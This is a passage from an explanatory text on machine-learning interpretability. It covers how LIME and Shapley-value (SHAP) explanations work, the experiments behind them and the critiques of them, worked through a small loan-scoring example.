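When no readable model predicts well enough, as often happens with images and text, developers have to explain a black box's predictions afterwards. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for doing this. More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the method and its variants.

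LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model can still behave simply near one case, much as a short stretch of a winding road is nearly straight. It makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the results. The surrogate's weights are the explanation. LIME is "model-agnostic," meaning that it works on any model.

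### From one case to a short list of weights

The person running LIME first chooses components that a human can recognize, which need not be the features the model uses. A text classifier may turn each word into numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so LIME works with the presence or absence of whole words. For a photograph, a separate program divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. For a table, the components are usually the features themselves. LIME represents the original case as a list of ones, $x'$, in which each 1 means that a component is switched on.

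LIME then makes altered copies. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many components to keep, then which ones, and switches the others off. In a text, it deletes the other words, and in a photograph, it paints the other patches grey. In a table, it replaces a feature's value with a reference value or one drawn from a suitable distribution. LIME represents each copy both as an on/off list $z'$ and as the actual text, image or table row $z$. It sends $z$ to the black box and records the output $f(z)$, such as the probability that a review is positive.

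Copies that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME weights each copy by its closeness:

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $D(x,z)$ is the distance between the original case $x$ and the copy. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest straight-line distance for images and, for text, cosine distance, which compares the mix of words. The *kernel width* $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A copy at distance zero has a weight of 1, one at distance $\sigma$ has 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02.

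LIME's explanation is the simple model that best balances fit and brevity. Out of a family $G$ of permitted surrogates, LIME looks for the member $g$ that makes this total smallest:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_x(z_i)\,\bigl[f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The sum over the $N$ altered copies is called the weighted loss. Each term is the squared difference between the black box's output and the surrogate's output for one copy, multiplied by that copy's weight. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity. In Ribeiro and colleagues' version, $G$ contains linear models. The penalty is zero for a surrogate with at most $K$ nonzero weights and infinite for any other, so it sets a hard limit on the length of the explanation.

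LIME selects the $K$ components with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero, because trying every set of $K$ words from a long document would take too long. It then fits a linear model to those $K$ alone. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree forest from 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

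Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. For one message, the words with the largest weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection, which was also present in the held-out messages.

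### One applicant, several explanations

The loan model is small enough to run LIME on by hand for the applicant with both a high income and a long credit history. These two facts have only four on/off combinations, so there is no need to sample. The model gives 0.8 with both facts on, 0.3 with either one alone, and 0.2 with neither.

If all four combinations have equal weight, the best linear fit is the points system from the first section, which starts at 0.1 and adds 0.30 for each fact. Now suppose that the weight halves with each fact switched off, so the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The fit moves closer to the applicant's own case. Each fact is now worth about 0.37, and the surrogate predicts 0.76 for the applicant, where the model gives 0.8. Narrower kernels continue in the same direction:

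| Kernel width | Weight with one fact off | Value of each fact | Surrogate's score for this applicant (model: 0.8) | Surrogate's score with neither fact (model: 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1.20 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The value of 0.50 is exactly what this applicant would lose if one fact changed. The value of 0.30 is the average of 0.50 and 0.10, the effect of the same fact on someone who lacks the other one. Both are reasonable summaries, but a reader who sees 0.50 beside each fact might conclude that the two together contribute 1.0, when they contribute 0.6.

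The ranking of the facts can change too. Suppose a third fact, such as having a guarantor, added 0.4 to everyone's score. With equal weights, LIME would rank the guarantor (0.40) above income (0.30). With a very narrow kernel, it would rank income (0.50) above the guarantor (0.40).

The applicant or loan officer sees only the final weights, so they can't tell which of these explanations they have received. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that this problem affects every *feature attribution*, meaning any explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in a prediction. Each method depends on a choice of what to compare the case with, which users rarely see. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report that choice with the result. Shapley values, the subject of the next section, can be computed from the same on/off combinations, weighted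 differently.

### Picking cases to convey the whole model

Each explanation covers only one case, and someone deciding whether to deploy a model can't read thousands of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added *submodular pick*, a procedure that chooses a small set of cases whose explanations together show as much of the model as possible.

LIME first explains every case in a collection and puts the results in a table $W$, with a row for each case and a column for each component. Each entry $W_{ij}$ is the size of component $j$'s weight in the explanation of case $i$, ignoring its sign. A component is important if it has large weights in many explanations, so its importance is $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$. The value of a set of cases $V$ is the total importance of the components that appear in at least one of their explanations:

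$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

The user sets a budget, such as ten cases, and the program repeatedly adds whichever case increases the total most. This quick method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. It also avoids repetition. If one chosen message already shows the words "God" and "Host", a second message with the same two words adds nothing to the total, however important they are.

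The formula counts whether a component has appeared, but not how its effect varies between cases. Once a user has seen the explanation for the loan applicant with both facts, income and history both count as covered, so an applicant with neither fact would add nothing to the total, even though a high income is worth 0.5 to the first applicant and only 0.1 to the second. A user could therefore read the whole selection and never learn about the interaction. The procedure also needs components that recur across cases, as words do. A patch in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left the choice of cases for images to future work.

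### The experiments that made LIME's reputation

To test whether LIME's explanations were faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers simple enough to show which words they used, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree. The classifiers sorted reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative, and each used at most ten words for any one review. LIME then listed ten words per review, using 15,000 copies of each review, and on average recovered over 90% of the words the classifier had used.

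This was a fairly easy test. It checked which words appeared in the explanation, not whether their weights were right. One of the two classifiers was also close to linear, the form LIME uses for its surrogate. The result shows that LIME can find a short list of reasons when one exists, but there may be no such list for a large neural network.

Ribeiro and colleagues next tested whether people could use the explanations to judge a model. They trained one classifier on the original newsgroup messages and another on a version from which they had removed many of the misleading words. They also collected 819 web pages about each of the two topics to test the classifiers on new material.

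| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test messages | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who relied on the original test would choose the worse classifier. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the researchers recruited people who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each participant saw up to six messages, with the most important words for each classifier side by side, and guessed which classifier would do better in the real world. They were good at this, especially when submodular pick had chosen the messages. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. But every group received explanations, so the experiment can't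 show how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

Other participants tried to repair the worse classifier. They read ten explanations and marked words that the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. Participants also largely agreed on what to remove. Of the roughly 200 words deleted, 174 were each marked by at least half of the participants.

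In the most famous experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever it saw snow or a light background. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow that it had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. They said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's highlights.

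| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that LIME can help people find a fault, at least when the fault is visible in the highlighted patches and the viewer knows that snow is irrelevant. The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, and the study had no comparison group to rule this out. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the classifier was bad by design. Less trust was the better answer, and a method that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall.

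The 2016 participants judged whole models, whereas a doctor or loan officer has to decide whether a model that is usually right is right about the case in front of them. Nobody measured whether the explanations led participants to accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. A later section covers subsequent studies that showed LIME's highlights to people making decisions with a model's advice.

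### What it means to switch something off

LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the components it switches off, such as patches of an image or words in a text. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so switching off patches will not reveal it as the reason. With text, LIME only removes words, so it can't identify a missing word that would have changed the prediction.

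Several variants change parts of LIME. DSEG-LIME uses an image model called Segment Anything to divide photographs into segments that make more sense to people. AudioLIME separates a recording into sources such as vocals and drums, so that a user can listen to the part that mattered. Anchors, a later method by LIME's inventors, replaces the weights with a rule. For a film review, the rule might be that the words "not bad" together indicate a positive opinion. Anchors also measures how many cases the rule applies to and how often it holds in those cases, which helps a reader avoid applying it too widely.

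Switching components off can also produce impossible cases. The hospital model in the previous section used counts of a patient's stays over the last 12, 6 and 3 months. If LIME changes these counts separately, it can create a patient with four stays in the last three months and none in the last year. The black box had no such patients in its training data, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits its surrogate to those predictions.

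A variant called CALIME tries to avoid impossible cases by learning from a reference dataset how features influence one another. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared it with LIME on 18 neural networks trained on six datasets. The paper measured fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. CALIME averaged 0.612 and LIME 0.502, but CALIME took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation, while LIME took about a fifth of a second or less.

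CALIME's more realistic samples improved the fit but made its explanations much less stable than LIME's. Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to each case, explained it again, and compared the five most important features before and after. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. LIME averaged 0.878 and CALIME only 0.435. A score of 0.43 means that two lists of five share three features.

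### How close is close enough

LIME's standard software sets the kernel width to $\tfrac{3}{4}\sqrt{n}$ for a table with $n$ features, which is about 2.7 for 13 features. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu argue in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) that a width this large can't count as local. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) instead used a width of 0.1 and only 200 copies of each case. At that width, a copy at a distance of 0.3 has a weight of about 0.0001, so it hardly affects the result.

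If LIME draws copies from a wide area and a very narrow kernel gives nearly all of them a tiny weight, the explanation rests on the few that happened to fall close by. Another run would draw different copies and could produce a different explanation. Two variants, GLIME and LEMON, deal with this by drawing copies directly from the chosen neighbourhood.

Shrestha and colleagues combined LEMON's sampling with a more flexible surrogate, made of straight segments that can bend at chosen points, and called the result HF-LIME. They measured the typical gap between the surrogate's probability and the black box's. These are the results for a random forest that classified wines:

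| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.041 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 (default) | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| 4.0 | 0.545 | 0.120 | 0.065 |

At the default width, LIME's surrogate was typically off by 0.376 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes its weights almost worthless as a description of the forest. LEMON's surrogate is also linear, so better sampling alone accounts for most of the improvement. Over five datasets and three kinds of black box, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. But for a neural network trained on breast cancer data, at the default width, LEMON had the lowest error, at 0.228, compared with 0.287 for HF-LIME and 0.985 for LIME.

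Each row of the table tests the surrogates on a different neighbourhood, so the table does not show that narrower is always better. A black box usually varies less in a small area, so almost any surrogate fits better there. For the loan applicant, as the weight on samples with one fact off falls from 1 to 0.1, the surrogate's weighted $R^2$ rises from 0.82 to 0.97, but its score for an applicant with neither fact moves further from the truth. For one of Shrestha and colleagues' models on liver data, LIME's error was larger at the narrower width, at 0.449 with a width of 0.3 compared with 0.025 at the default.

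*Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody knows the true local importance of the features in a real application, so a developer has nothing to tune the kernel width against. A variant called OptiLIME chooses the width automatically by balancing fidelity and stability, but the balance still depends on how much weight each aim receives. It seems more sensible to choose the width based on the user's question. A narrow kernel gives the right answer if a loan officer wants to know what would happen if one fact changed, but a wide one comes closer if she wants to know how much income matters to applicants in general.

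### When more samples do not help

Taking more copies makes LIME's results less random, but it doesn't make a straight line fit a curved model. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) showed this by checking whether LIME's surrogate reproduces the prediction it is supposed to explain. They explained ten predictions on each of 16 datasets, using five features and 5,000 copies for each prediction. The black boxes were neural networks with outputs from −1 to 1.

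LIME's surrogate did not exactly match the network's prediction in any of the 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on the easiest dataset to 0.783 on the hardest. In seven of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1, more than half the distance between the two classes. The loan example has a smaller gap, with the surrogate giving 0.76 where the model gives 0.8. LIME's objective minimizes the average error over the neighbourhood and does not require an exact match at the centre.

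Koriche and colleagues add this requirement and call it anchoring. They compared the two approaches on cases for which the surrogate gives the same prediction as for the original case. If the explanation has captured what matters, the black box should also give those cases the same output. On a credit approval dataset, the network gave a different decision in 4.3% of such cases with LIME and 0.7% with an exact version of their method. LIME did worse on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, and its error was typically 1.3 times as large. On the four datasets where they varied the sample size, anchored explanations from 100 copies did better than LIME explanations from 100,000.

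Koriche and colleagues designed their method with this measure in mind, and LIME often had the lower average error over the neighbourhood. Anchoring also does not solve the kernel problem. If the surrogate for the loan applicant must output exactly 0.8, each fact is worth 0.37 with equal weights and 0.40 when the weight halves for each fact switched off.

Khadka and colleagues argue that LIME's surrogate reveals little about what would change the model's decision if the case is far from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to another. Nearly all the altered copies of such a case will fall in the same class. Their method, ABLE, begins with 150 points near the case. For each one, it searches for a small change that flips the model's decision, and then for a small change that flips it back. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the boundary, and ABLE fits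 its linear model to these pairs.

The best version of ABLE had an average $R^2$ of 0.906, compared with LIME's 0.502. On one network, which predicted the type of forest cover, the scores were 0.972 and 0.026. But Khadka and colleagues scored each method on copies from its own neighbourhood, and they chose a small neighbourhood for ABLE because it gave the best fit. Some of ABLE's lead may therefore come from an easier test. Three of the four versions also need access to the inside of the network. The fourth, which averaged 0.831, needs only the network's outputs, as LIME does. ABLE's explanations suit a user who wants to know what separates approval from refusal, but counterfactual explanations answer that question more directly.

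Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, replace the linear surrogate with a decision tree whose splits are gradual. Even an ordinary tree would reproduce the loan model exactly at any kernel width. Their tests on neural networks had mixed results:

| Dataset | $R^2$, linear surrogate | $R^2$, ordinary tree | $R^2$, gradual tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
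| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The gradual tree fit best on seven of eight datasets, but the plain linear model was clearly better on Ames Housing. The form of the surrogate has to suit the black box near the case being explained, as with the two summaries of the loan model in the first section. A tree also takes longer to read than five weights, and flexible surrogates vary more between runs. On the Digits data, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same case fell from 0.980 with the linear surrogate to 0.816 with the gradual tree.

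Knab and colleagues list nearly 50 variants of LIME, but half came without public code, and many of the papers introducing them compared the new method only with plain LIME. The gains can disappear when someone else runs the comparison. In Khadka and colleagues' tests, GLIME had the same average $R^2$ as LIME, 0.502, and US-LIME, which favours copies that the model is unsure about, scored 0.516. A simpler precaution, which Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016, works with any variant. The developer measures how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and shows users that figure along with the weights.

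## Shapley values: dividing a prediction among its inputs

LIME fits a line near a case, but the line's value for that case can differ from the model's prediction. Shapley values divide a prediction among the features so that the parts plus a starting score always add up to the prediction. They come from cooperative game theory, which studies groups whose members earn something together. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to split the earnings when each player's contribution depends on who has already joined. For a model, the players are the features, and the earnings are the difference between the prediction and the starting score.

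The loan applicant with both a high income and a long credit history scores 0.8, and an applicant with neither scores 0.2. Shapley values divide the difference of 0.6 between the two facts. If income is added first, it raises the score by 0.1 and history then adds 0.5. In the opposite order, history adds 0.1 and income adds 0.5. Each fact's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.3, so the full score is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8.

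With $n$ features, let $v(S)$ be the score when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

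A fact's Shapley value can differ from the amount the score would drop without that fact. In the formula from the section on readable models, each of the applicant's two facts adds 0.1 by itself, and the two together add another 0.4. Each fact's Shapley value is its own 0.1 plus half of the joint 0.4, or 0.3. But losing either fact removes its own 0.1 and the whole joint 0.4, so if this applicant's income fell, the score would drop by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. A loan officer who misread the share of 0.3 as the drop would expect a score of 0.5, just enough for approval, when the model would decline the loan.

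### The conditions that single out the formula

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total meets four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey list. The shares must add up to the total. Two features that always contribute the same amount must get equal shares, and a feature that never contributes anything must get zero. Finally, if one game is the sum of two others, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in those two.

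The loan model shows why only one division satisfies these conditions. The amount by which its score exceeds 0.2 is the sum of three pieces, which are 0.1 for income, 0.1 for history and 0.4 for having both. The zero rule gives the first piece to income and the second to history, and the equal-shares rule splits the third evenly between them. Adding up the pieces gives each fact 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Any game can be broken down into pieces of this kind, so the same argument determines the shares for a model with any number of features.

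Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed explaining predictions this way in 2010, according to *shapr* (2025), the description of a software package for Shapley values. The method became popular through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, released with open-source code. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They then asked which explanations of this form have three properties:

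- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the shares add up to the prediction.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's share doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee concluded that only Shapley values have all three properties. They considered the equal-shares rule redundant, but van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample and shows that the proof needs the rule. For instance, a method that always added income first would give income 0.1 and history 0.5. It would have all three properties but treat two interchangeable facts differently. The result holds when the equal-shares rule is restored as a fourth condition.

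Lundberg and Lee also asked people on Mechanical Turk to divide credit. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. In another, three men together earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the second answered four and the third none. The Shapley values are 1 for each symptom when a patient has both, and $3, $2 and nothing for the men. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or another method, DeepLIFT. This suggests that people find the division fair in small examples whose rules they know, but the study didn't test whether they can use the shares to understand a model without being told its rules.

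### Compared with whom?

The proof assumes that someone has already chosen $v$, and different choices give different shares. The simplest choice is the *baseline*, the case or group from which the explanation starts. For the same loan applicant and the same model, three baselines give three explanations:

| Baseline | Starting score | Share of high income | Share of long history |
|---|---|---|---|
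| An applicant with neither fact | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| An applicant with only a long history | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The average of all four kinds, equally common | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row adds up to 0.8. In the second row, credit history gets zero because the comparison applicant has the same history. The baseline works like the foil in Miller's account of explanation. The second row explains why this applicant scored higher than someone with the same history and a low income. A reader who saw the zero without knowing the baseline might conclude that the model ignores credit history.

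*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the shares. A black image may seem a natural baseline for a photograph, but a person's age has no equivalent. Instead of using a single reference point, SHAP usually averages over a set of real cases, called the background data, but somebody still has to choose that set. A bank could use all its applicants or only those it approved, and a declined applicant would probably learn more from the second comparison.

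### Computing the values

The exact formula needs $v$ for every set of features. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features. One shortcut is to draw random orders of the features and average what each feature adds. *KernelSHAP*, Lundberg and Lee's method for any model, needs fewer calls to the model for similar accuracy. It fits a line to altered copies, as LIME does, but weights each copy by

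$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features left on. With ten features, a copy with one or nine features on has a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five on has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as copies move away from the case. The copies with everything on or everything off have infinite weight, so the fitted line has to match the model exactly at both. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all the copies with these weights returns the Shapley values. In practice the program uses a sample of copies, and the result is an estimate.

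In the loan example, SHAP's linear surrogate must give 0.2 with both facts off and 0.8 with both on, and the best fit gives each fact 0.3. The surrogate then gives 0.5 for an applicant with just one fact, where the model gives 0.3. It matches the model exactly for the case being explained and the baseline, but it can be quite inaccurate for inputs between them, which many what-if questions are about.

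For models made of decision trees, such as XGBoost, *TreeSHAP* calculates the values exactly. Shares add up across trees, so it can handle one tree at a time. It works down the branches, tracking how feature sets of each size would reach each leaf, instead of running the model on every set. The work grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of five, that is about 400,000 steps. Going through every subset of 50 features would take about a million billion steps. The result has no sampling error, but it still depends on the baseline and the treatment of absent features.

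Shapley values for a linear model also need no sampling if absent features are filled in independently. Each feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In a blog post defending SHAP, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar shows that the Shapley values for an additive model reproduce the model's curves. SHAP therefore adds little to an explainable boosting machine without pair terms, because the machine's graphs already contain the same information.

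### What to put in place of an absent feature

Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the program has to fill in the features outside $S$. In *marginal* or *interventional* filling, it draws their values from the background data without regard to the features it has kept. In *conditional* or *observational* filling, it draws values that fit the kept features, so that a patient with a large waist also gets a high body weight. The two methods give the same result when features are independent, but features in real data rarely are.

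Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference between independent and conditional filling with a model that returns its first feature, either 0 or 1, and ignores the second. In the data, the two values are equally common and the second feature always equals the first. When both features are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. Independent filling gives all of it to the first feature. With conditional filling, knowing either feature reveals the other, so each gets 0.25 even though the model never uses the second.

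Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, then approximated it with independent filling because that is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation is the better definition. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so an explanation should describe what happens when someone sets an input and leaves the others alone, regardless of how the features are related in the outside world.

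Independent filling, like LIME, can create impossible cases, and the shares then depend on the model's arbitrary predictions for those cases. *shapr* warns that the results can mislead when features are highly dependent. Conditional filling avoids most impossible cases, but the developer has to estimate how each set of features depends on the rest, which is hard with many features and limited data.

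*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include both of SHAP's inventors, argues that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the purpose. It describes independent filling as "true to the model" and conditional filling as "true to the data". The first test used a model that predicted loan defaults. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. But this result was almost guaranteed because the model was linear, and for a linear model independent filling ranks first the features whose change to the average moves the score most. The test also changed features that applicants may not be able to change.

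In the second test, the team took real gene measurements from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional filling spread credit across the group, and the team found more of the 40 genes using its ranking. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, because the gene the model picked may not be the one that matters.

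The same spreading can mislead someone who wants to know what a model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, including waist size but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional filling gave it a share and reduced the shares of the others. They suggest that this could help auditors detect when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature such as race. But a share for race would not show that the model uses race as an input, and an auditor who drew that conclusion would repeat the mistake that Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

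A third option, in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), fills in absent features according to how the known ones affect them. If a high income helps people build a long credit history, part of income's effect on the score comes through credit history. Filling in features independently leaves out this indirect effect, whereas the causal version can include it. To use the causal version, the developer must know which features affect which. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count this need for causal reasoning against the whole approach. Shapley values seemed attractive because a few simple conditions determined the answer, but the repairs reintroduce difficult judgements about the world.

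### Credit for features that can't change the answer

A more basic objection applies even when features are independent and Shapley values are calculated exactly. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. No feature can be dropped from such a set without losing the guarantee. They call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no such set, and show that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values while relevant ones can have a value of zero.

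The loan model has a mild form of the problem. For an applicant with a low income and a long history, the history is irrelevant because the low income guarantees a refusal. Yet if approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, history gets +0.125 and income gets −0.375, measured from the average prediction for the four kinds of applicant. This seems defensible, since a long history improves the chances of applicants in general.

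Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a case that is harder to defend:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, feature 1 guarantees the output and feature 2 makes no difference. If all rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75. When feature 1 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and feature 2 adds nothing. When feature 2 comes first, it raises the expected output by 0.5, to 1.25, and feature 1 then lowers it by 0.25. Averaging over the two orders gives zero for feature 1, the only feature that matters here, and assigns all the credit, 0.25, to the irrelevant feature 2.

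Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 61.72% an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all functions and inputs, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% of cases and had the largest Shapley value in about 0.16%. Most of these functions are also very unlike models trained on data, so the figures don't measure how often the problem arises in practice.

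Even in realistic models, Shapley values can give credit to a feature that played no part in the prediction. *Regional Explanations* describes a model that switches between two formulas depending on one feature. Suppose a lender uses one formula for personal loans and another for business loans, and the two types are equally common. A personal applicant's company turnover doesn't affect the score. But in half of the orders, turnover is added before the type of loan, while the calculation is still averaging over both formulas. If the features are independent, turnover therefore gets a quarter of the credit that the business formula alone would give it.

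One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. A Shapley value divides the difference between a prediction and the average, and someone who learned only that feature 2 was 1 would expect a higher output. In 2019, Janzing and colleagues used similar reasoning against the criticism that two features with the same role in a formula can get unequal shares. They said that the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that a zero for an all-important feature would still mislead decision-makers, even if Shapley values had such a meaning. It also notes that the method's advocates had promised more, including that the contributions would reflect any effect a feature had on the output.

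Both sides accept the arithmetic, and both have a point. Feature 1's zero is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, and a single number hides the cancellation. The objection shows that people are wrong to read a zero as "this feature didn't matter" or the largest value as "this feature decided the case," as they commonly do. The values still divide up a difference from the average, but few people who see a bar chart of SHAP values will read it that narrowly.

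Molnar defends imperfect explanation methods on more practical grounds, comparing them to toasters, which have a net benefit even though he once got a shock from one. In his experience, SHAP and other methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. He admits this evidence is anecdotal, and showing whether the methods do more good than harm would require a representative sample of their uses.

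In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), the same critics narrowed their objection to the choice of $v$ and kept Shapley's formula. In their repaired version, $v(S)$ is 1 if the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the refused applicant with a long history, income gets 1 and history gets 0. For the approved applicant with both facts, each gets 0.5. These scores reflect which facts are relevant, but they no longer show whether a fact helped or hurt, or by how much. Checking for guarantees is also hard for complex models, so the software can check a sample of cases instead. Létoffé and colleagues compared the software's top five features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to almost 0 on images of handwritten digits. The two versions measure different things, but the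 comparison can't show which one helps users more.

### Choosing between SHAP and LIME, and reporting either

SHAP is the better choice when the user wants to account for the whole gap between a prediction and a meaningful baseline, for example why one house has a higher estimated price than the local average. It is especially useful for tree models, where TreeSHAP removes the random variation between runs. LIME suits a user who wants a short list of words or image patches, or a description of how the model behaves near one case. If the user has only one or two what-if questions, changing the input and running the model again is simpler and more accurate.

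Neither method's numbers mean much without the choices behind them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces variation in SHAP's explanations to three sources: the sampling of feature sets, the background data and the training of the model itself. For SHAP and LIME, a useful report would include the following:

| What to state | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | Probability, log odds or decision | The same |
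| Comparison | Baseline or background data | What replaces a switched-off component |
| Altered cases | Independent, conditional or causal filling | How the program draws the copies |
| Weighting | Fixed by Shapley's formula | Distance measure and kernel width |
| Reliability | Exact or sampled, and the spread between runs | Number of copies, fit and the spread between runs |

A user needs a shorter explanation that also prevents the usual misreading. For the loan applicant, it could be: "You scored 0.8, compared with 0.2 for someone with a low income and a short credit history. We divide the difference equally between your income and your history, 0.3 each. If either one fell to that level, your score would drop to 0.3 and we would decline the loan."

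## Counterfactuals, and what the law requires people to be told

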